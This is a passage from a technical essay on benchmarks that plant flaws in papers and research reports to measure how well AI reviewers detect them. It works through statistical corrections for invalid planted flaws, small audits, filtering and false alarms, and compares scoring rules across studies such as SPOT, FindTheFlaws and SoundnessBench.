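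Under the working definition, the same edit can be a planted flaw for an auditor who has the code or logs but not for one who has only the paper. For example, if the paper says that the two sets of examples were separate, only the auditor with the code or logs can see that they overlapped. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* plants p-hacking, among other errors, in papers, and such an edit has to leave some sign in the text that the researchers searched for a significant result.

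Changing a single sentence about the results is sometimes enough to plant a flaw. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in manuscripts. One edit adds "(p = 0.08)" to the claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline". This is a flaw under the usual 5% threshold, but not in a paper that had announced a threshold of 10%. Another edit changes a statement that the training and test data don't overlap into "we train and evaluate on the same split". This is a flaw under nearly any standard, and it also contradicts an accurate description elsewhere in the paper.

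The most realistic flaw to plant in a number may be a true value in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real results attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A planter could copy this by reporting the tutored group's reading score as its mathematics score. A checker that only tests whether a number appears somewhere in the project's files will accept nearly all of these misplaced values. The study's own checker instead traced numbers back to their sources, but most of the claims it couldn't confirm were in fact traceable, so a failure to confirm a number is weak evidence that the number is wrong.

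A planter can also build a known answer into the data instead of changing the analysis. *SleuthBench* (2026) inserts patterns into tables of data, such as quality problems or a particular relationship between a feature and an outcome, and asks AI systems to find them. Because the patterns are new, a model can't find them by recalling a famous dataset. This tests whether an analyst can find patterns in data, not whether a reviewer can find a fault in someone else's analysis, but planters could use the same tables as simulated data with a known truth.

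### Misstated sources

Research reports and literature reviews rely mainly on other documents. "Deep research" systems, AI tools that search the web and write cited reports, now produce many of them. A planter can change how such a report describes a source, and anyone with the source can check the description.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, includes a natural example. One report claimed that the UK's competition authority had closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but cited a page from the authority that gives the date as 3 November. The study found that between 10% and 20% of claims in such reports couldn't be verified from their citations. Some of those claims were true, such as a correct price for a company takeover that was cited to a page that had never existed. The record for a flaw like this should state both the fact ("the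 price was $35 billion") and the claim about the source ("this page reports the price"), because an edit can make one false while the other stays true.

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) automates the check by pairing each claim with its cited source and asking an AI judge whether the source supports it. This works well for a date but is harder when a sentence contains several claims. In an example from *DeepFact* (2026), a report said that a study had used "multi-hop" question sets, whose answers combine several facts, including Natural Questions. An AI judge marked the sentence as supported because the study had used Natural Questions, but a human marked it as contradicted because people generally regard that set as single-hop. Each had a point about part of the sentence. A planter can avoid this disagreement by changing one claim and quoting the exact source passage that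 contradicts it.

Dropping a condition, such as weekly attendance, from a source's finding is subtler than changing a date. *DeepFact* lists dropping a condition as a type of error, along with emphasizing a large relative gain on a tiny base. Its example of the second is a 50% improvement that raises a rate from 0.2% to only 0.3%.

### Missing evidence and bad advice

A review can quote its sources accurately and still mislead by leaving others out. But every review leaves out most of what people have written, so a missing study is a flaw only if the review should have included it. A reader can't establish that unless the review states how it searched for studies.

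Suppose a review covers all randomised trials of after-school tutoring in two named databases. The search finds twelve trials of equal size. In eight, tutoring raised scores by an average of 3 points, and in the other four it made no difference, so the overall average is 2 points. A planter deletes those four trials, and the average rises to 3. Someone who repeats the search can show that four trials are missing. If the reviewer can't search, the planter can leave in the statement that the search found twelve trials, and a careful reader will notice that only eight are reported. Leaving out the four trials would be correct if they had tested online tutoring and the review covered only in-person tutoring.

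Many reports don't describe a search. For these, the planter can give the reviewer a fixed folder of sources and state that the report should reflect everything relevant in it. *ReportBench* (2025) instead has AI systems write reports on subjects that published surveys already cover, and measures how much each report's references overlap with the survey's. This overlap is convenient for grading many reports, but it is weak evidence that any particular omission is a flaw, because the survey's references are also a selection.

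A recommendation needs a stated aim to be judged against. Suppose a report shows that tutoring costs £300 per pupil and raises scores by 3 points (£100 per point), while smaller classes cost £900 per pupil and raise scores by 4.5 points (£200 per point). If the stated aim is the lowest cost per point, changing the recommendation from tutoring to smaller classes plants a flaw. If the aim is the largest improvement for under £1,000 per pupil, the same change corrects an error. If the report states no aim, it is debatable whether the change is a flaw.

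*Time to REFLECT* (2026) plants errors in the output of research agents to test AI judges, then checks that each changed version has the intended type of error. The categories it takes from earlier work include incomplete coverage, straying from the topic and citations that don't support the text. The check is easiest to trust for citations. It is harder to trust for incomplete coverage, because a judge can agree that a report covers less than it did without agreeing that it should have covered more.

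*DREAM* (2026) tested whether automatic scores for research reports drop when the reasoning is bad. The researchers compared well-reasoned reports with versions that read just as fluently but contained circular arguments or unsupported claims. The flaws lowered scores on RACE, an existing measure, by an average of about 9%, and several flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones. Scores on *DREAM*'s own measure of reasoning fell by about 40%, but a lower score doesn't show whether the system detected the planted flaw or marked the report down for something else.

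## Reading the detection rate when some flaws are not real

Even after careful filtering and judging, some of the flaws in a test won't be real. Suppose people judge a sample of the edits and accept 86% as real flaws, and an AI reviewer finds 60% of the recorded flaws. That 60% combines the rate at which the reviewer finds real flaws with the rate at which it flags harmless edits. A short calculation can separate the two rates.

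### Correcting for false flaws

Call a recorded flaw that isn't real a false flaw. A reviewer "finds" one when it raises the recorded objection even though the edit did no damage. Let $v$ be the validity rate, $r$ the share of real flaws that the reviewer finds, and $f$ the share of false flaws that it finds. The observed detection rate $d$ is then

$$d = v\,r + (1 - v)\,f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{d - (1 - v)\,f}{v}.$$

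If the reviewer finds 10% of the false flaws, the example gives

$$r = \frac{0.60 - 0.14 \times 0.10}{0.86} \approx 0.68.$$

The reviewer finds about 68% of the real flaws, eight points more than its raw score.

The planter has to estimate $f$. If it were zero, the corrected rate would be 70%, and if it were 30%, the corrected rate would be 65%. If the reviewer found 60% of the false flaws, the rate would need no correction, because the reviewer would be treating real and false flaws alike. Planters can estimate $f$ by counting how often the reviewer raises the made-up objection to the neutral edits used to test a filter. This estimate is probably too low, because the planter meant the false flaws to do harm, so they may look more suspicious than a neutral edit such as a change of spelling.

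Even a perfect reviewer, one that finds every real flaw and ignores every false one, scores only $v$, or 86% in this example. A higher score means that the reviewer got credit for false flaws or that the judges were too strict. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, the best reviewer flagged 83.3% of the altered claims, but the auditor accepted only seven of the ten altered claims in the sample. If 70% of all the altered claims were real flaws, the reviewer must have objected to at least 44% of the false ones:

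$$f \ge \frac{0.833 - 0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.44.$$

This is a rough estimate from ten audited claims, and some of the rejected ones were debatable.

False flaws can also change the ranking of two reviewers. Suppose reviewer A finds 68% of the real flaws and flags 10% of the false ones, while reviewer B finds 66% and flags 30%. If 86% of the planted flaws are real, A's measured detection rate is 59.9% and B's is 61.0%. B scores higher because it flags more of the false flaws, even though it finds fewer of the real ones.

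### What a small audit leaves open

So far the validity rate has been a known number, but it usually comes from a small sample. The auditor in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* accepted 33 of 40 edits, or 82.5%. A 95% confidence interval that suits small samples, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

$$\frac{\hat v + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat v(1-\hat v)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

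where $\hat v = 0.825$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$. It runs from about 68% to 91%. The table shows what this does to a reviewer with an observed rate of 60% that finds 10% of the false flaws.

| Edits audited | Edits accepted | 95% interval for the validity rate | Corrected detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33 | 68% to 91% | 65% to 83% |
| 400 | 330 | 78% to 86% | 68% to 74% |

Based on the small audit, the reviewer might be missing a third of the real flaws or only a sixth, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on it. This uncertainty matters less when comparing two reviewers on the same set of flaws, because an error in the validity rate shifts both corrected scores in the same direction. A second reviewer that scored 50% and also found 10% of the false flaws would have a lower corrected score than the first at any validity rate in the table.

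The interval accounts only for chance in which edits were audited. If the judges accepted too many flaws because they had seen a persuasive flaw record, auditing 400 edits would give a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

### Removing easy flaws makes the problem worse

Planters often use a model to filter out the flaws it can find, to keep the test difficult. Suppose a planter makes 1,000 edits, 100 of which are false flaws, and the filter model finds 70% of the real flaws and 10% of the false ones.

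| | Real flaws | False flaws | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Removed because the model found them | 630 | 10 | 2% |
| Left in the test | 270 | 90 | 25% |

The filter removes most of the real flaws but hardly any of the false ones, because a harmless edit contains nothing for the model to find. The validity rate therefore falls from 90% to 75%. A perfect reviewer would then score 75%, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it missed a quarter of the real flaws.

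A better filter model makes this worse. If it found 90% of the real flaws, 90 real and 90 false flaws would remain, so half the flaws in the test would be false. Planters who keep replacing their filter with the newest model therefore also have to write harder real flaws, or false ones will gradually come to make up most of the test.

In *Tampered ML*, judges accepted 93% of the pairs that three strong models had all solved but only 66% of the pairs that none had solved. This drop is smaller when nearly all the edits are real to begin with. That may be why people still accepted about 93% of the errors they checked from Xi and colleagues, who kept only the errors that a fresh copy of the planting model missed.

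The planter should first audit the hard items, the flaws that most or all reviewers missed. In the example, the 360 edits that the filter model missed contain 90 of the 100 false flaws, while 360 edits chosen at random would contain about 36. If there are too many hard items to check, the planter can audit a random sample at each level of difficulty and weight the results, as in the earlier estimate for *Tampered ML*. Including a few easy items keeps the judges from assuming that every item is suspect.

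The planter should also check some of the flaws that reviewers found. Otherwise the only false flaws removed are ones that count against reviewers, while the ones that earned them credit stay in. Suppose a fussy reviewer finds 70% of the 900 real flaws and half of the 100 false ones. Removing only the missed false flaws would give a score of 680 out of 950, or 71.6%, which is still close to the true 70%.

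Sometimes the list of unfound errors is short enough for an expert to check by hand. When Litvak pooled the results of all his general-purpose models, only nine of the 100 planted errors had been missed, and two paid reviewing services found two of those, leaving seven. One of the services, Refine, cost $8.77 for each error it caught, compared with about four cents for the leading general-purpose models.

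*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) applies the same idea to physics questions. An ordinary error rate combines the model's mistakes, the grader's mistakes and faults in the questions or reference answers. The researchers had experts identify the source of each error reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then corrected the scores. They conclude that models have nearly saturated some leading physics benchmarks.

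### The right place or the right reason

The detection rate depends on what counts as finding a flaw. The loosest rule counts any statement that the work is flawed, while stricter rules require the reviewer to point to the right passage or explain what is wrong.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this choice matters. It contains five collections of worked solutions and arguments in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, most with expert notes on the errors. For one collection, a model drafted wrong solutions to graduate-level science questions, and experts revised most of the drafts to make the errors subtler. Models had to judge whether a solution was correct or flawed and identify the error.

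| Model | Flawed solutions it called flawed | Flawed solutions in which it identified the first error | Correct solutions it called flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date, but the differences between the columns are still informative. o3-mini called nearly all of the flawed solutions flawed, but in about a third of the flawed solutions it gave that verdict without identifying the recorded error. It also called almost half of the correct solutions flawed.

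Requiring reviewers to name the right error is fairer only if people would agree on which error that is. Recchia and colleagues asked their experts to give each flawed solution a clear first error. They couldn't afford a second set of experts to confirm the location, so they showed a language model the correct and flawed solutions together and asked it to find the first error. Its answer matched the recorded error 73.8% of the time on the science questions and 92.6% on a set of mostly mathematical ones. The researchers suggest that people could disagree too, because a misleading statement may still be technically true. The lower figure suggests that requiring the exact step would sometimes fail a reviewer who had understood the problem, though a model isn't a substitute for a panel of experts.

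Experts also had trouble with errors that nobody had planted. Another collection contains GPT-4's answers, most of them wrong, to medical exam questions. Two clinicians reviewed each answer. They could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, but they agreed only 61% of the time. When other clinicians took the same test as the models, they recognised 44% of the flawed answers. In the flawed cases graded, their explanations matched the recorded explanation 34% of the time, compared with 66% for o3-mini.

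Faulty reasoning was even harder to identify when the conclusion was true. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments with faulty reasons but a correct conclusion about whether a computer program worked. A second programmer named the same fault as the first in only 26% of cases, and the best model did so in 24%. The researchers think some of these cases were ambiguous.

A sensible rule is to give credit if the comment would lead the author to fix the flaw, whichever passage the reviewer quotes. In the tutoring trial, a reviewer who quotes only the conclusion but writes that the tutored pupils may have been keener from the start earns credit. A reviewer who quotes the right sentence, "Teachers chose which of the 400 pupils received tutoring", but only asks how many teachers there were does not, because the question doesn't identify the flaw.

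The person or model that awards credit also makes mistakes. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, lists an automatic scorer with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.98 on cases where the human checkers agreed. So 91% of the detections it credited were genuine, and it credited 98% of the genuine ones. If a scorer like this reported a detection rate of 60%, the true rate would be about

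$$0.60 \times \frac{0.91}{0.98} \approx 0.56.$$

This correction comes before the one for false flaws.

### Complaints that match nothing in the record

A reviewer usually reports problems that nobody planted. Some are false alarms and others are real flaws in the original. Suppose a reviewer lists eight problems in the edited tutoring report. One is the planted flaw, three are real flaws from the original, and four are false alarms. Only one of the eight looks correct if the planter checks the list only against the flaw record, but four do if people judge every problem on the list.

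*To Err Is Human* shows how many real errors the first method can discard. Its AI checker reported 316 mistakes in 60 published papers, and reviewers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. None of the 263 were planted, so scoring against a flaw record would have counted them all as false alarms. People judged only 86 of them substantive, so about two-thirds were real but minor. The same checker found 60% of the mistakes planted in other papers, ranging from 53.8% for cross-references to 66.7% for formulas.

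Other models report errors in most of what they are given. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, reported "clear errors" in 58% of the articles from a humanities journal and 95% of those from a sustainability journal, with rates for the other six journals in between. Many published papers contain mistakes, so some of these reports may be right. But the number of reported errors varied much more between models than between journals, which suggests that the reports reflect the models' tendencies more than the articles' quality.

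*SciReview*, the benchmark in which experts plant conceptual errors in research texts, has a scoring rule that disqualifies a run for a single false positive. In results presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, GPT-5.4 recovered an average of 62% of the planted errors without this rule, the most of the three models tested, but scored 10% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% with the rule, a drop of at most 17 points, since its score without the rule was no higher than GPT-5.4's.

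One interpretation, which *SciReview* favours, is that a high score without a penalty can come from matching surface patterns instead of working through the argument. But disqualification is also a harsh rule for anyone who writes long reviews. If 83% of a reviewer's complaints are right, about the precision in *To Err Is Human*, and each is right or wrong independently, the chance that a list of ten contains no mistake is

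$$0.83^{10} \approx 0.16.$$

This fairly accurate reviewer would lose all credit in 84% of its runs, compared with 31% for a reviewer with the same precision that stopped after two complaints. The rule makes sense if one false accusation does great harm, but otherwise it mostly rewards reviewers for making fewer complaints.

The result also depends on what counts as a false positive. If it means any complaint that isn't in the expert's record, a reviewer can lose its whole score for noticing a real weakness in the original. Neither of *SciReview*'s two published abstracts defines the term, and they describe the test's exclusions differently. According to one, the test leaves out errors that break the text's internal coherence; according to the other, it leaves out rewritten definitions that preserve coherence. The first rule would exclude changing the number of pupils in one sentence so that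 it contradicts a table, and the second would exclude redefining "regular attendance" throughout the report from every week to every other week. Both rules could apply at once, but people who read different abstracts would have different ideas of what the models had to find.

Models behave differently across tests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals with the help of 45 scientists. In that study, GPT models tended to make few points of mostly good quality, and Gemini models generally made more points of lower quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, with a recall of only 14%. How a model behaves under *SciReview*'s penalty may therefore depend as much on the instructions and scoring as on the model.

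False alarms are easier to count when the test includes items that nobody altered. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) corrupted citations in legal documents and asked models to find them. Models found nearly all the easy corruptions, but only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hard ones in court opinions. GPT-4o, a fairly old model, found the most hard corruptions but also raised more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false-alarm rate, 4.1%, but found fewer of the hard corruptions than two versions of the smaller Claude Sonnet. A lawyer checking a large number of good citations might still prefer Opus because it would wrongly flag fewer of them.

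For a long report, the planter can take a random sample of the complaints that match no planted flaw and ask people to sort them into real weaknesses, trivial or debatable points, and false alarms. The planter can then report the number of false alarms per document alongside the detection rate. A reviewer should get no credit for raising a recorded objection if they also raise it against the original document.

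### Errors that nobody planted

A reviewer that finds planted flaws might still miss the mistakes that researchers really make. Testing it on natural mistakes requires another way to confirm that they are mistakes. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) searched authors' withdrawal notices and PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published research. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could identify it from the paper alone. Their benchmark, SPOT, has 91 errors from 83 papers. Authors corrected 59 of the errors and retracted papers over the other 32.

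This standard should give a validity rate close to 100%, because few authors would retract a paper over an imaginary mistake. But it includes only errors that the authors have admitted, so it misses those that nobody has noticed and those that the authors still dispute. Of the 91 errors in SPOT, 82 are faulty equations or proofs, duplicated images or inconsistent data, and only two concern the setup of an experiment. If a study's design can't support its conclusion, the authors are more likely to argue about it than to admit it. SPOT is therefore of little use for studying the debatable kinds of error that make planted flaws hard to define.

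The best of the models that Son and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, with a precision of 6.1%. To get credit, a model had to give the right location and describe the same error, and any complaint that didn't match a listed error counted as a false alarm. To check whether unlisted complaints were really wrong, experts reviewed those that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made about two of the papers. In a mathematics paper, both models' complaints were only about the one section that the real error didn't affect. In a chemistry paper, o3 flagged a mismatch between the recommended acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 and the 0.2 used, but the lower numbers described the final mixture and the higher one the acid before mixing. Gemini flagged a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres, which the researchers believe is a real typo. It was the only unlisted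 error that either model identified correctly.

Son and colleagues conclude that such finds are very unlikely. Two papers are weak evidence for that, and in *To Err Is Human*, people confirmed most of the problems the checker reported. That study used a different checker and counted minor mistakes, so both results may be right.

The number of attempts also affects the score. In a single run o3 found 18.4% of the errors, but over four runs it found 37.8% at least once. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeating a review also adds false alarms. If a model lists ten problems per run and has a 10% chance each time of including the critical error, ten runs produce about 100 problems to check. If the runs are independent, the chance that the critical error is among them is only $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

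Jayaram and colleagues tested newer systems on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) with a single request. Google's own tool, which divides a paper into sections and spends more computing time on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%). The much lower figure of 21.1% covered every type of error in SPOT, and o3 had already found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors over four runs. The newer test also gave credit for any description logically equivalent to the recorded error, which Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge is a looser rule than SPOT's. The retractions date from 2024 or later, so newer models might have seen some of them in training.

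Jayaram and colleagues give no count of false alarms for this test, but they do report a survey of authors who tried the tool on their own papers before submitting them to two conferences. Over 90% of respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said it was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can evidently tolerate a fair number of false alarms when they know the paper well enough to dismiss them, but an overseer who can't check the analysis can't tell which ones to dismiss.

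In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared planted and natural flaws more directly. They took papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and had a model extract the hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. The collection has 641 proposals from papers whose methods reviewers rated as sound and 458 from papers they rated poorly. GPT-5.4 rejected 64.6% of the proposals from poorly rated papers, the highest rate among twelve models, which averaged 26.0%.

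The researchers also planted flaws in 100 of the sound proposals by replacing the datasets and measures with ones from another field. GPT-5.4 had approved 77% of the originals. It rejected 99% of the changed versions, but less than two-thirds of the proposals with natural flaws.

The planted flaws were deliberately severe and all of one type, so they were probably much easier. But the natural flaws may also include false ones. The conference's reviewers had read the full papers and may have marked some down for results that the models never saw. The correction formula can test whether this explains the gap. GPT-5.4 rejected 25.4% of the sound proposals. If it rejected wrongly labelled proposals at the same rate and would have caught 99% of the truly unsound ones, then

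$$0.646 = 0.99\,v + 0.254\,(1 - v), \qquad v \approx 0.53.$$

Wrong labels could explain the gap only if nearly half of the low ratings were wrong. Other data from Ho and colleagues, who had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, make that unlikely. Among these proposals, GPT-5.4 rejected 72.6% of those that the conference had rated poorly, and 75.4% of those that the researchers also considered unsound. Better labels raised its score by only about three points, so most of the gap must have another cause, such as the severity of the planted flaws.

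GPT-5.4 sometimes noticed a natural flaw but approved the proposal anyway. One proposal claimed that its method would save computing power but included no measure of efficiency, and GPT-5.4 mentioned the omission but still judged the proposal sound. This response would pass if graded on naming the flaw but fail if graded on the verdict. Stricter instructions didn't help, because when Ho and colleagues told the models to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, including the sound ones.
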